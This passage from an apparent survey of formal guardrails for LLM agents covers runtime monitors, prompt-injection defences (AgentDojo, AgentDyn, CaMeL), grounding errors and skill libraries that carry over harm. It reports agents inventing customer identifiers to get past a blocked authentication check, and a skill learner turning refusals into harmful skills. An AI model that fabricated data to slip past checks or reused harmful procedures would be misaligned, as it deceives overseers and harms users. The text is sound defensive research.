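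He and colleagues also added Soteria's components one at a time on the airline tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini, an unverified plan led to 13 violations. Verifying the plan reduced them to 10, adding sub-plans raised them to 12, and adding the monitor brought them to zero. With Gemini 3 Flash, the numbers were 27, 24, 22 and zero. The monitor therefore prevented most of the violations in these tests. They did not run the monitor without a plan, so the results don't show how much the proof adds to it.

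Soteria's lead over other monitors may also be smaller than the table suggests. In five repeated runs with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries, Soteria's average safe success rate was 50.8% and AgentSpec's was 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. AgentSpec still allowed 4.4 violations per run.

Planning added a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds to each turn of a conversation, depending on the model, and about 5 to 8 seconds in the slowest 1% of turns. An airline task with Opus cost $0.80 instead of $0.32. On Toolathlon, where the agent planned only once, Soteria was cheaper than no guardrail with every model because the agent wasted fewer steps. The monitor took negligible time.

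### Rules for one call at a time

AgentSpec, the main comparison above, is a language for writing a monitor's rules. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give each rule a trigger, a list of conditions and a response. The rule about private records could look like this:

```
rule @keep_private
trigger send_email
check private_record_read
      !recipient_is_internal
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Instead of stopping the agent, a rule can make it ask the user, run a different action or prompt the language model to reconsider. A programmer has to supply the code that checks whether each condition is true.

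In Wang and colleagues' own tests, AgentSpec prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions on RedCode-Exec, a set of risky programming requests. It also eliminated every hazard in ten categories of household robot task and made a simulated car obey traffic laws in every scenario. Checking the rules took milliseconds.

These results are much better than AgentSpec's in Soteria's tests, where it left 7 to 21 violations on the airline tasks. The two sets of tests measure different things, and He and colleagues had to translate their formulas into AgentSpec's format. A monitor that enforced the airline rules exactly would have blocked every forbidden call, so the translated rules probably expressed less than the originals. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the rule languages and the translation than about monitoring in general.

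Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, prove properties of the monitor's own code. A language model turns a safety request into a policy function in Python, along with preconditions and postconditions. After automatic tests, a verifier called Nagini tries to prove

{precondition} policy {postcondition}

A successful proof means that if the precondition is true when the function starts, the postcondition is true when it ends. If the proof fails, the error goes back to the language model, which revises the code or the conditions.

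The proof does not cover two steps. First, language models write both the function and the conditions from the same request, so if both contain the same misreading of it, the proof will still succeed. Second, another language model fills in the function's arguments from the agent's data at runtime. If it labels an outside consultant as an internal recipient, the verified function will approve the email. Miculicich and colleagues chose a model for this step because the data may be unstructured and fixed code would be less flexible.

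The VeriGuard paper tests the system on attacks from Agent Security Bench, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and on two access-control benchmarks. Each access-control request has a correct answer, so false blocks can be counted directly.

### ActGov and CaMeL against prompt injection

The remaining two systems are mainly defences against injected instructions. Before each tool call, *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reduces the situation to a fixed list of facts, each with a few possible values. Ordinary code computes most of them, such as whether the call sends data out and whether the agent has already made a sensitive read. A language model supplies the rest, such as whether an argument came from the user or from untrusted text. The policy then allows or denies the call based only on these values.

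Because the combinations are finite, a solver called Z3 can check the policy against all of them before deployment. For each safety requirement A, it looks for a combination of facts r and a decision v such that

Domain(r) ∧ Policy(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v)

Z3 looks for a possible situation in which the policy's decision breaks the requirement. If it finds one, a language model revises the policy. The requirement holds in every possible situation if no such case exists. For the email assistant, Z3 could prove that the policy never allows an outside message after a sensitive read, but it could not show that the agent's use of search_notes counts as a sensitive read.

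CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, restricts the interpreter instead. A language model writes a program in a subset of Python, and the interpreter labels data by origin and checks the labels before each tool call, so the protection does not depend on the model recognizing an attack. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a follow-up paper, points out that Python features such as exceptions and reflection make it hard to guarantee where information flows, and proposes a simpler language with bounded loops and explicit conditions.

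Zhang and colleagues tested their own adaptation of CaMeL alongside ActGov on two benchmarks. In AgentDojo, injected instructions appear in emails, web pages and other tool results. AgentDyn is harder because the agent must follow some legitimate instructions from third parties while ignoring malicious ones. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack and the share of attacks that succeeded.

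| Benchmark and model | Tasks, no defence | Tasks, ActGov | Tasks, CaMeL | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, ActGov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn, Qwen3.6-flash | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| AgentDyn, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 76.7% | 60.0% | 0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |
| AgentDyn, MiniMax-M2.5 | 65.0% | 61.7% | 0% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o mini | 46.7% | 43.3% | 0% | 11.1% | 0.7% |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3.6-flash | 85.7% | 71.4% | 18.4% | 6.9% | 0% |
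| AgentDojo, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 87.8% | 75.5% | 20.4% | 6.1% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, MiniMax-M2.5 | 85.7% | 73.5% | 22.4% | 3.1% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o mini | 65.3% | 61.2% | 30.6% | 3.6% | 0% |

On AgentDyn, ActGov reduced successful attacks from between 10 and 31 out of 280 to one or two, but it also lowered task completion by up to 17 percentage points. CaMeL let through almost no attacks, but it completed no tasks on AgentDyn. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to CaMeL's fixed structure, since many of the tasks require the agent to choose its next target from something it has just read. Their adaptation may also have made CaMeL perform worse, so its failure to complete any tasks is weak evidence about the original system.

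ActGov was not the best system in every test either. On AgentDojo with DeepSeek-v4-pro, an older defence called Progent, which limits the agent's tool privileges, completed 81.6% of tasks and let through 0.8% of attacks. Whether ActGov did better on this test depends on how much harm a successful attack does.

GPT-5.5 drafted ActGov's policies from half of the benchmark's cases, each of which combines a user task with an attack. Humans reviewed the policies, and Zhang and colleagues tested them on the other half of the cases. The AgentDyn scores without attacks are consistent with 60 tasks, which is every user task in that benchmark, so many tasks probably appeared in both halves.

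### Which results can be compared

Figures can be compared within each table, subject to the reservations about AgentSpec and CaMeL, but not between papers, because each counts different things as violations. Soteria's violations are broken company rules in conversations with no attacker, ActGov's are successful attacks, and AgentSpec's include unsafe programs. No common test includes VeriGuard, whose code Zhang and colleagues could not obtain.

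Neither Soteria nor ActGov reports how often its monitor blocks a harmless call. The drop in completed tasks is only a rough substitute, because an agent can recover from a false block. In Soteria's tests, adding the monitor did not reduce the number of airline tasks completed. Delay is also hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues give no timings for ActGov. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, lists a measured overhead in milliseconds for only one of six enforcement systems, AgentSpec.

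Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature approach but warn that making only safe calls does not guarantee that an agent completes its task safely. They cite a study on τ-Bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. When the monitor blocked the normal route, the agents invented customer identifiers to get past the authentication check. Dantas and colleagues call the lost performance the "verifier tax".

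This trade-off probably does not hold in general. The study used two fairly small open models, and nobody has replicated its figures. In Soteria's tests, agents with only an AgentSpec monitor still safely completed 26% to 56% of the airline tasks. Another system in the survey, Agent-C, steers the model towards a permitted call while the model is still writing it. With GPT-5, Agent-C raised the share of runs that followed the rules from 83.7% to 100% and the share of completed tasks from 66.1% to 70.6%. Results seem to depend heavily on what the agent can do after an action is blocked. The evidence is limited throughout, and the survey gives its lowest certainty rating to seven of the field's nine main claims.

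### What the guarantee covers

He and colleagues say that Soteria provides a hard guarantee of conformance. More exactly, no call will break the formalized safety rules if every call passes through the monitor and the monitor's information is correct. This guarantee does not depend on the language model's weights, just as a shield's proof does not depend on the network it corrects. But the formulas may not accurately express the policy.

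One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen. A customer wanted to cancel a reservation that did not qualify for cancellation. The agent upgraded it to business class, which does qualify, and then cancelled it. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy does not permit. Yet their eligibility formula only requires an earlier lookup that shows business class. The monitor would have made the agent in the example check for flown flights, but an agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again and confirmed that nobody had flown would satisfy both of their cancellation formulas.

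Many such errors could enter during translation. The survey reports that when GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, 96.1% of its translations were valid PDDL but only 24.8% meant the same as the original. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. These figures come from one benchmark and old models, and planning problems differ from company policies, so the rate for current systems could be very different. The gap still shows that a translation can pass every syntax check and be wrong.

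AgentSpec reports results closer to actual use. When OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, wrote the rules for household robots, 95.6% of the cases the rules flagged were real hazards, but the rules caught only 71.0% of all hazards. Its rules for simulated driving prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. The monitor would have enforced the rules perfectly, but it would still have missed any hazards they didn't cover.

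The usual answer to this problem is human review. He and colleagues validate every formula by hand, and Zhang and colleagues have administrators confirm the final policy. Review helps, but He and colleagues still found and corrected wrong or missing formulas while auditing their results. They don't give an error rate, and the corrections mean that the formulas were not finalized before the experiment.

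The monitor's information can be wrong too. Soteria checks each tool's result against the tool's contract and stops if they disagree, but by then the tool has acted. The check would also not help with search_notes if that tool's contract does not cover privacy. Zhang and colleagues accept that ActGov relies on a language model to interpret text, and argue that making the model choose from a few fixed values limits the damage. This is reasonable, but a single wrong value can be enough to let an email out. Both of their benchmarks are older than ActGov, so the attacks in them probably do not target the model's interpretation of text.

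Learning adds to these problems when it gives the agent new tools or new kinds of task. When Zhang and colleagues applied their AgentDojo policy to AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded, but DeepSeek-v4-pro completed only 10% of tasks, compared with 60% under the policy built for AgentDyn. When they applied the AgentDyn policy to AgentDojo, task completion fell from 75.5% to 22.4%. A frozen policy can thus stay safe in a new setting by blocking almost everything, and somebody then has to extend it and check it again.

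An agent's memory can also let it break a rule that the monitor enforces correctly within each task. Suppose the email assistant reads Ortiz's file on Monday and saves a summary. On Tuesday it starts a new task, and the automaton is back in Open. The assistant can then send the summary to the supplier because it hasn't read a private record during the new task. To prevent this, the system has to save the "private" label with the summary and restore it whenever the assistant loads the text.

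## Whether the symbols match the world

The email monitor let private text out because one fact was missing from its record. Every guarantee described so far depends on facts like that one. A proof shows what follows if the predicates and the world model are true. But a neural network often supplies the predicates, and nobody can prove that its output is right for every image or paragraph it might receive.

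### A correct program with a false fact

Suppose a household robot is carrying a pot of hot soup to the table and runs this skill:

```
if path_clear(table):
    drive_to(table)
else:
    wait()
```

An engineer can prove that the robot never starts to drive when path_clear is false. But if a child in a white shirt sits in front of a white cupboard, the network that sets path_clear may wrongly output "true". The interpreter then takes the correct branch for that value, and the robot drives into the child. The proof is still valid because it covers only how the program responds to the predicate's value. A shield would not help if it took the value from the same network.

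Small error rates add up over a long task. If each check has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 50 checks is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. With an error rate of 0.1%, it would still be about 5%.

Some of these errors are harmless, since a robot that wrongly classifies its path as blocked only waits. But a low average error rate can still include dangerous errors. If the path is blocked in one check out of 100, a network that always outputs "clear" is wrong only 1% of the time, but it misses every obstacle. The relevant safety measure is the share of blocked paths that the network labels clear.

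Real errors are also often correlated, because the same cause affects many checks. Suppose low sun blinds the camera in 2% of runs, making half of the checks in those runs wrong, and there are no errors in other runs. The average error rate is still 1%, and the chance of at least one error in a run of 50 checks falls from 39% to about 2%. But checking twice helps much less, because two successive checks are both wrong 0.5% of the time, compared with 0.01% if the errors were independent. Adding a sensor that does not depend on light would help more than checking again with the same camera.

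In an agent with a skill library, all the skills may share one grounding network. A fault in that network can affect every skill at once, including those that had worked reliably for months.

### Shields that do not know the exact state

A shield can allow for missing information by permitting an action only if it is safe in every state that fits the observations. Suppose a robot approaching a corner can see only 1 metre of the path ahead. Somebody could be standing just out of sight, so the robot must be able to stop within that metre. If it can brake at 2 m/s², it needs v²/4 metres to stop from speed v, ignoring reaction time, so the shield limits it to 2 m/s until it can see further.

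The adaptive shields of Feng and colleagues do something similar for noisy measurements. Both approaches need a correct description of the sensor. The corner rule assumes that the robot detects anyone in view, and the train's shield assumes that the noise has a known distribution. A network that recognizes people in camera images has no such description.

An engineer can only measure how often the network fails. If it makes no mistake on 3,000 blocked paths, the engineer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about one in 1,000, because a network with that error rate would pass the test only 5% of the time. This assumes that the test cases are independent and come from the same conditions the robot will meet. The result also applies only to the network the engineer tested. If the robot retrains the network every night, the engineer has to repeat the test after each retraining or find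 some other reason to trust the new weights.

### How a network can obey the rules and get the meanings wrong

The most direct way to train a grounding network is to label examples of every predicate by hand, which is expensive. Designers therefore often label only the final answer and rely on the rules to give the predicates their intended meanings. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) show in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* that a network can reach the best possible training score even when its predicates, which this literature calls concepts, have unintended meanings. They call such a solution a reasoning shortcut.

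Their example is a car with the rule

pedestrian ∨ red_light → stop

Suppose a network is trained on street scenes labelled "stop" or "go". If it reports a red light whenever it detects a pedestrian, it still gets every label right, because the car has to stop in both cases. But if engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive into a pedestrian because the network reported a red light instead.

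Marconato and colleagues give a formula for counting the ways in which a network can do this. It counts every mapping α from the true concepts g to the predicted ones that still leads to the right label β(g):

Σ_α 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data}

The car, for example, faces four situations: no pedestrian or red light, only a pedestrian, only a red light, or both. The network must identify the first correctly, since no other combination of concepts leads to "go". It can label each of the other three situations as any of the three combinations that lead to "stop". That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings, and only one of them is correct. More data would not help, because all four situations are already in the training set.

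The formula also shows which remedies should work. If the designer also trains the network on the ambulance's rule, which requires a stop only for pedestrians, 4 mappings remain. All of them get pedestrians right, but three can still be wrong about the light when a pedestrian is present. If the designer instead lets each predicted concept depend only on the corresponding true one (disentanglement), only the correct mapping remains.

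In experiments with complete training data, Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neurosymbolic system until each had 30 near-optimal runs. On a task about the parity of three bits, every run learned a shortcut. On a task that required adding two handwritten digits, between 83% and 100% of runs learned one, depending on the system. No runs learned a shortcut when the systems used disentanglement.

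Disentanglement was not enough when the training data left out some combinations. The table shows F1 scores for versions of DeepProbLog, which guarantees that its answers comply with the rules. All of these versions used disentanglement. An F1 score combines the share of cases the system finds with the share of its findings that are right, and 100 is perfect.

| Task | Score on final answers | Score on concepts |
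|---|---|---|
| Adding digits, 16 of the 100 possible pairs in training | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| The same, with some concept labels and an entropy term | 91.9 | 88.0 |
| Adding digits, a few pairs only | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Adding and multiplying the same pairs | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Choosing actions in real driving scenes | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| The same, with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

The entropy term rewards the network for using all concepts about equally often. Neither this term nor the concept labels worked on its own on the first task.

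The most relevant result comes from the driving task, where the system had to infer 21 concepts from video frames. Its design guaranteed that its answers obeyed rules such as "if the car stops, it does not move forward", but the concepts from which it derived those answers were often wrong. Even with concept labels, the concept score stayed near 60, partly because some of the human annotations were poor.

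### What happens to meanings over a series of tasks

In a companion study, *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) trained networks on one task after another. The rules could change between tasks, but the concepts were supposed to keep the same meanings.

The rules helped when they left no room for shortcuts. Unlike a network's last layer, a logical rule cannot be forgotten. The task was again to add digits, with higher digits appearing in later tasks. The strongest ordinary method, which replays stored examples together with the old network's outputs, reached 68.3% accuracy over all tasks in a system with the rules and 18.6% in a purely neural one, even though the neural system had labels for 10% of the concepts.

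Another sequence did allow shortcuts. Its first task contained only even digits, in four combinations: 0 + 6 = 6, 4 + 6 = 10, 2 + 8 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. A network that reads 0 as 1, 2 as 3, 4 and 6 as 5, and 8 as 7 gets all four sums right. The second task contained only odd digits. Neither task forces the network to distinguish even digits from odd ones, so it can later get a sum such as 4 + 5 wrong.

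The third sequence asked whether two objects had the same colour or shape. In a simplified version, the network first learns to tell grey from red. When it then has to compare green and blue objects, it can put the four colours into two groups and still answer every question in both tasks correctly. This grouping changes the meanings of the first two colours, and the change can't be detected from the rules or from accuracy on old tasks.

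Without concept labels, accuracy on new combinations of familiar digits or objects was about 10% in the first sequence and about 25% in the second. Labels alone did not solve the problem. Ordinary replay preserves the answers but not the concepts, so a network that had learned good concepts in one task corrupted them in the next.

The remedy was concept rehearsal. The system stores some old examples with the concept probabilities that the earlier network gave them, and penalizes the new network for departing from those probabilities. Marconato and colleagues prove a bound that explains why this should work:

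new loss on old tasks ≤ old loss on old tasks + γ × change in the concepts

Here γ is a finite constant that depends on the architecture, the rules and the data. Concept rehearsal raised accuracy on new combinations by about 40 points for digits and 60 for objects, compared with the strongest ordinary method. It needed labels for only 1% of the training data, about 30 examples per task for the digits and 12 for the objects.

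This is the most useful result in the section for an agent that keeps learning, but it is not a guarantee, because the bound covers all past examples and the system rehearses only those it stored. Rehearsal also preserves right and wrong concepts equally well, so someone still has to supply the first labels. The experiments covered at most nine short tasks, with digits and simple rendered objects.

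### Finding and preventing shortcuts

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) later studied whether a designer can rule out shortcuts before training, treating this as a logic problem in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*. Suppose a network has four outputs, n₀ to n₃, that should stand for the digits 0 to 3 respectively. The rules are that n₀ and n₃ add up to 3, and so do n₁ and n₂. If each output stands for a different digit, 8 assignments satisfy both rules, and the 7 unintended ones are shortcuts.

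Their program searches for such alternatives and adds constraints until only the intended assignment remains. In the example, one extra rule fixes n₁ as 1. The paper states that this leaves 4 assignments, but that count includes assignments in which two outputs share a digit. If all four outputs must differ, as in the original count of 8, only 2 assignments remain, and fixing n₀ as 0 removes the last shortcut.

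Takemura and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. If the rules are free of shortcuts, any network that fully satisfies them has the intended concepts, but it may still misidentify those concepts in a new photograph. The method also needs explicit rules over a finite set of concepts, which many agents based on language models do not have.

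Other researchers change how the network learns. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, put rules and constraints into one matrix and found that how a designer connects the logic to the network strongly affects shortcuts. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes giving the network a few labelled examples of each concept and having it classify new inputs by their similarity to those examples. This greatly reduces the number of shortcuts if the concepts form separate clusters in the network's internal representation, but not all do.

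An agent can also learn its predicates from rewards. In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) call it unrealistic to assume that the correct grounding is known in advance. Their agent uses the same experience to learn to follow instructions in linear temporal logic and to recognize the symbols in them. It did about as well as an agent given the true symbols.

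*DeepDFA* (2026) reports that agents learned to recognize symbols they had to avoid more easily than their targets, because touching a forbidden symbol immediately produced a negative reward. This apparent safety advantage depends on making the mistake first, which is harmless in a simulator, but a real robot that learned to recognize children this way would have to hit one.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) conclude in their overview, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, that no remedy is best in every case. Labels and additional tasks work well but take a lot of resources, and the less demanding methods exclude only some shortcuts. Renaming the concepts after training works if the network has swapped two of them, but not if it has merged them. They also point out that a formal proof that a car always stops for pedestrians gives little assurance if the network's "pedestrian"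 means something else.

Marconato and colleagues report that these systems tend to be very confident even about badly grounded concepts, so blocking actions when the network is unsure is unlikely to catch such cases. One remedy is to train 5 to 10 networks that solve the same task with concepts that differ as much as possible. The networks agree on concepts that the rules fix and disagree where the rules leave room for a shortcut. For the soup robot, a shield could then require all the networks to agree that the path is clear. This would not help if none of them could distinguish a child from the cupboard.

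### Checking the network against the robot's own state

A robot can also compare the network's judgement with evidence from outside the network. *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot arm that follows instructions such as "put the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet and close it". A fixed grammar divides the instruction into picking up the bowl, placing it and closing the drawer. One network moves the arm, and a smaller one uses the images and the arm's state to judge when each step is finished.

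The system moves on to the next step only if this judgement passes a symbolic test, the gate. After a "pick" step, the gate requires that the last command closed the gripper and that the gripper's fingers are still some distance apart, which suggests something is between them. After a "place" step, the arm must have held something during that step and then released it. The gate uses only the gripper's commands and position, so bad lighting cannot affect it.

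Zhu and colleagues compared each advance to a new step with the simulator's record of what had happened. With the gate, 68.2% of advances matched a real milestone within a short time, compared with 23.2% without it. Even with the gate, almost a third had no such match, perhaps partly because the gate has no test for steps that don't use the gripper and leaves them to the network. The gate also can't detect whether the arm is holding the right object.

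The gate had a much smaller effect on success. On long tasks, the full system succeeded in 40.6% of episodes, compared with 39.0% without the gate. Most of the system's advantage over its base model came from other parts, such as telling the arm which step it is on. In 100 trials with a real arm, the full system succeeded 60 times and the base model 40 times. The gate's main contribution is therefore a more accurate record of what the robot has done, which monitoring also requires.

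### Checking explanations against new observations

Knowledge that was true when an agent saved it may not apply to its current situation. *OntoAct* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. A language model reads old records and proposes general rules, each with the conditions under which it applies. The model later uses these rules to form hypotheses about the current situation, and a symbolic verifier compares each condition with the latest readings.

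A condition can be true, false or unknown. The verifier refutes a hypothesis if any of its conditions is false, confirms it if all are true, and otherwise leaves it open. A later reading or a failed repair can still refute a confirmed hypothesis. Some actions, such as repairs that depend on a diagnosis, require a confirmed hypothesis.

Lee and colleagues tested this in a factory game. The agent received maintenance logs from a plant and had to find and repair a hidden fault. The table compares OntoAct with IfR, the strongest competitor, which saves its rules in ordinary language. Both used GPT-5.6 Luna.

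| Plant | Faults repaired, IfR | Faults repaired, OntoAct | Failed repairs per task, IfR | Failed repairs per task, OntoAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 64.3% | 78.6% | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| Medium | 66.7% | 83.3% | 11.9 | 2.4 |
| Large | 65.0% | 90.0% | 17.8 | 1.6 |

With the stronger model GPT-5.6 Terra, OntoAct repaired every fault in the medium plant and made 0.44 failed repairs per task. Other agents also repaired more faults with stronger models or more reasoning, but still made 8 to 14 failed repairs per task. In a real factory each failed repair could do damage, so for safety the difference in failed repairs matters more than the success rate.

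Checking actions before taking them had a clear effect in Mars, a survival game with altered rules. Lee and colleagues looked at resource requirements that both OntoAct and IfR had learned correctly. OntoAct's language model proposed 70 actions that violated these requirements, and the verifier stopped them all. IfR carried out 20 such actions and changed its plan only after they had failed. But when the game changed its terrain, survival rules and task requirements all at once, no method did well. OntoAct scored 1.27%, and plain prompting scored 1.80%.

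OntoAct blocks an action when a condition is false, but not merely because a reading is missing, and this limits what it offers for safety. The choice makes sense for an agent that has to explore, since blocking on every missing reading can stop it from acting. NeSyC, another system in the comparison, learned conditions that were too strict for Mars and spent much of its time waiting. The soup robot, though, should treat an unknown path as blocked. A designer could decide how to treat missing readings separately for each action, according to how much harm the action could do.

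The readings in the factory came directly from the game, so the tests cover missing and outdated information but not sensor errors. The types of object and relation were fixed in advance, and the rules of each world did not change during a run. Lee and colleagues describe the verifier as a step towards auditability, "not a safety guarantee".

### The dispute over modelling the open world

These methods reduce the gap between symbols and the world in a kitchen or a factory game, but researchers disagree about whether anyone can close it for AI systems that act in the world at large. The most ambitious proposal, "guaranteed safe AI" (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024), requires a world model, a specification, and a verifier that provides a checkable proof that the system meets the specification under the world model.

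The train with its shield is a small example of all three. The proposal extends the idea to far more capable systems. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop it, and announced £59 million for the programme in 2024. ARIA planned to use advanced AI to help experts write the models and specifications, and to produce controllers with proofs for uses such as energy networks.

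Critics answer that nobody can write an adequate model of the open world, or check one. The train's model needs a position, a speed and a few constants. The harm that an email can do depends on who reads it, what they already know and what they decide to do, and no equation covers that. A proof also cannot show that a model is true. Only observation can, and it brings back the problems of limited tests and correlated errors. If the proof itself is correct, then for a given run

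P(violation) ≤ P(world model wrong) + P(grounding wrong)

Suppose the grounding fails in one run out of 1,000. Then the bound can't fall below 0.1%, however good the proof is.

Supporters can reply that a model only has to include the actual outcome among those it allows, as REVEL's worst-case model does, rather than predict which one will occur. This is easier because a bound on braking is simpler to justify than an exact value. But wider bounds block more actions, and they help only with quantities that someone thought to include in the model.

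Another reply is to limit the domain. A railway keeps people off the track so that a simple model is nearly true, and a company can give its email assistant five tools instead of a web browser. This is the most convincing reply because it changes the world to fit the model, but it concedes much of the critics' point, since many people want AI agents for work whose domain nobody can limit in this way.

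The last reply is that proofs are taking less work to produce now that AI systems can write them. Nobody has to trust the system that wrote a proof, because a small program can check it. Engineers could therefore produce a new proof each time an agent changes a skill, and could model larger domains than before. But a proof can pass the check even if the world model it relies on is false. AI systems could also help find errors in the model, by suggesting what it leaves out or by searching for observations that contradict it, though the model may still be wrong if the search finds nothing.

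## Tests of how safety changes as agents accumulate skills

An agent with an accurate world model can still learn a harmful habit, because predicting outcomes does not determine which ones to avoid. A shield or monitor would block the habit if its specification covered it. Many agents that save skills have no such specification, so researchers need experiments to determine whether learning makes these agents less safe.

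In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a failure they call skill misevolution. An agent completes a task that includes a harmful step, and its learning method saves the whole procedure as a skill. When someone later makes a harmless request, the agent follows the skill and causes harm that nobody asked for this time.

Suppose a user tells the email assistant to file a signed contract, send a copy to an outside address and treat this as the standard way to file contracts. The assistant saves these steps as a skill. A month later, a colleague who knows nothing about this asks it to file another contract in the standard way. The assistant loads the skill and sends that contract to the outside address too.

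Mao and colleagues divide this failure into three gates:

- **Authoring.** The learning method writes a harmful procedure into a skill.
- **Retrieval.** The agent loads that skill for a later task.
- **Execution.** The agent follows the harmful step.

An agent with a library full of harmful skills would score well on a test that measures only final harm if it happened not to load those skills during the test. A differently worded request could still cause the agent to load them and do harm.

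### A test in which only the library survives

The benchmark has 525 tasks in 25 episodes of 21 tasks each. An adversary writes nine of the tasks in each episode.

| Tasks in the episode | Type | Does the agent learn from them? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3, 7–9 and 13–15 | Malicious | Yes, after each group of three |
| 4–6, 10–12 and 16–18 | Harmless work of a related kind | Yes, after each group of three |
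| 19–21 | Harmless work in a new session | No |

Every task starts in a fresh copy of the computing environment with a new conversation. After each task, the test system discards the files, running programs and chat history, and keeps only the skill library. Before the last three tasks, the system exports the skills as text files and loads them into a clean agent. Mao and colleagues had also checked that an agent without skills did the harmless tasks safely, so any consistent increase in harm in the new session must come from the library.

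The experiments covered four agent programs, Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw, all running the language model MiniMax-M2.7. Each program was tested with five methods of learning skills, and Hermes was also tested with its built-in method, for a total of 21 combinations. One language model judged whether the agent had caused harm and whether it had finished the useful work. Another rated each saved skill from 1 (safe) to 5, and skills rated 3 or higher counted as unsafe.

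### How often harm carried over

All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 loaded at least one of them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. During the learning phase, agents in 15 combinations completed a larger share of harmless tasks than the same agents did without learning. But agents in 17 combinations also did the harm in a larger share of malicious tasks, so a developer who compared methods only by how many harmless tasks they completed would miss the danger.

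The table gives the results for OpenClaw.

| Learning method | Harm done on malicious tasks | Harm done in the new session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 1.3% |
| EvoSkill | 75.6% | 28.0% |
| SkillClaw | 46.7% | 1.3% |
| AutoSkill | 65.3% | 14.7% |
| SkillsVote | 56.0% | 2.7% |
| SkillOpt | 52.0% | 0.0% |

The size of the effect matters more than the number of combinations. SkillClaw's 1.3% is one task out of 75, the same rate as the agent that learned nothing, and the count of 15 seems to include such cases. But EvoSkill caused harm in at least 25% of new-session tasks with every agent.

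EvoSkill's results partly reflect how the test defined success. EvoSkill learns from failures, and the test counted a malicious task as failed if the agent did no harm, so EvoSkill learned from refusals how to do the harm next time. The test also reported completed harm to SkillsVote and SkillOpt as a success. This is realistic if the person rating the agent wants the harm, but it is a severe test of these methods. The definition of success can't explain all the results, because AutoSkill learns from every task, whether or not the task succeeded, and it still caused harm in 14.7% to 29.3% of new-session tasks.

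Mao and colleagues also ran a control in which harmless tasks replaced the malicious ones. Average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, and the agents completed about as much useful work as before. Most of the harm therefore came from the malicious tasks. But with Hermes's built-in method, the agent caused harm in 4 of 75 tasks even after learning only from harmless work.

Averaged over two combinations, three malicious tasks were enough to raise harm in new sessions from 16.0% to 35.3%, and nine raised it to 41.3%. Mixing harmless tasks into the same updates did not weaken the effect. During learning, the agent caused harm in 40.7% of the harmless tasks when the malicious tasks came early in the episode, compared with 19.8% when they came late, because more harmless tasks followed an early bad update.

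The exact rates also seem uncertain. In these runs, Claude Code with AutoSkill caused harm in 34.7% of new-session tasks under what looks like the standard schedule, compared with 16.0% in the main experiment. The 16.0% average without malicious tasks is also surprising, since agents without learning caused almost no harm in the main experiment. Chance variation between runs or some difference in the setup could explain these discrepancies.

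The results come from a single base model. They also do not estimate how often such harm would occur in ordinary use, because Mao and colleagues used an automated search to find attack patterns that carry over and built the benchmark from the three that held up. The judging is less of a concern, since the models' labels matched the majority label from three people on 93.3% of 450 task records and 91% of about 100 skills. Two human raters agreed with each other 93.8% of the time.

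### SafeEvolve: checking skills when they are saved and when they are used

Mao and colleagues propose a defence called SafeEvolve, which works around an existing learning method:

1. The learning method proposes a new or revised skill.
2. A language model, the critic, reads the proposal and its lineage, a record of where the skill came from, how it has changed, what earlier checks found and what happened when the agent used it. The critic gives the skill a risk score ρ between 0 and 1 and marks the unsafe passages.
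3. A second prompt, the deleter, has a model remove those passages or narrow a rule that is too general. It may not add anything, not even a safeguard. The critic then checks the result, and the system allows at most two such rounds.
4. If the repaired skill still loads and has a lower risk score, it replaces the proposal. Otherwise, the original enters the library with the critic's findings attached.
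5. For each later task, the system ranks skills by u − ρ, where u is the skill's estimated usefulness.
6. When a task causes harm, the system adds one to the harm count of every skill that the agent loaded. It retires a skill after two harmful uses or when its risk reaches 0.6. It also retires skills that prove to be of little use, and keeps at most 32.

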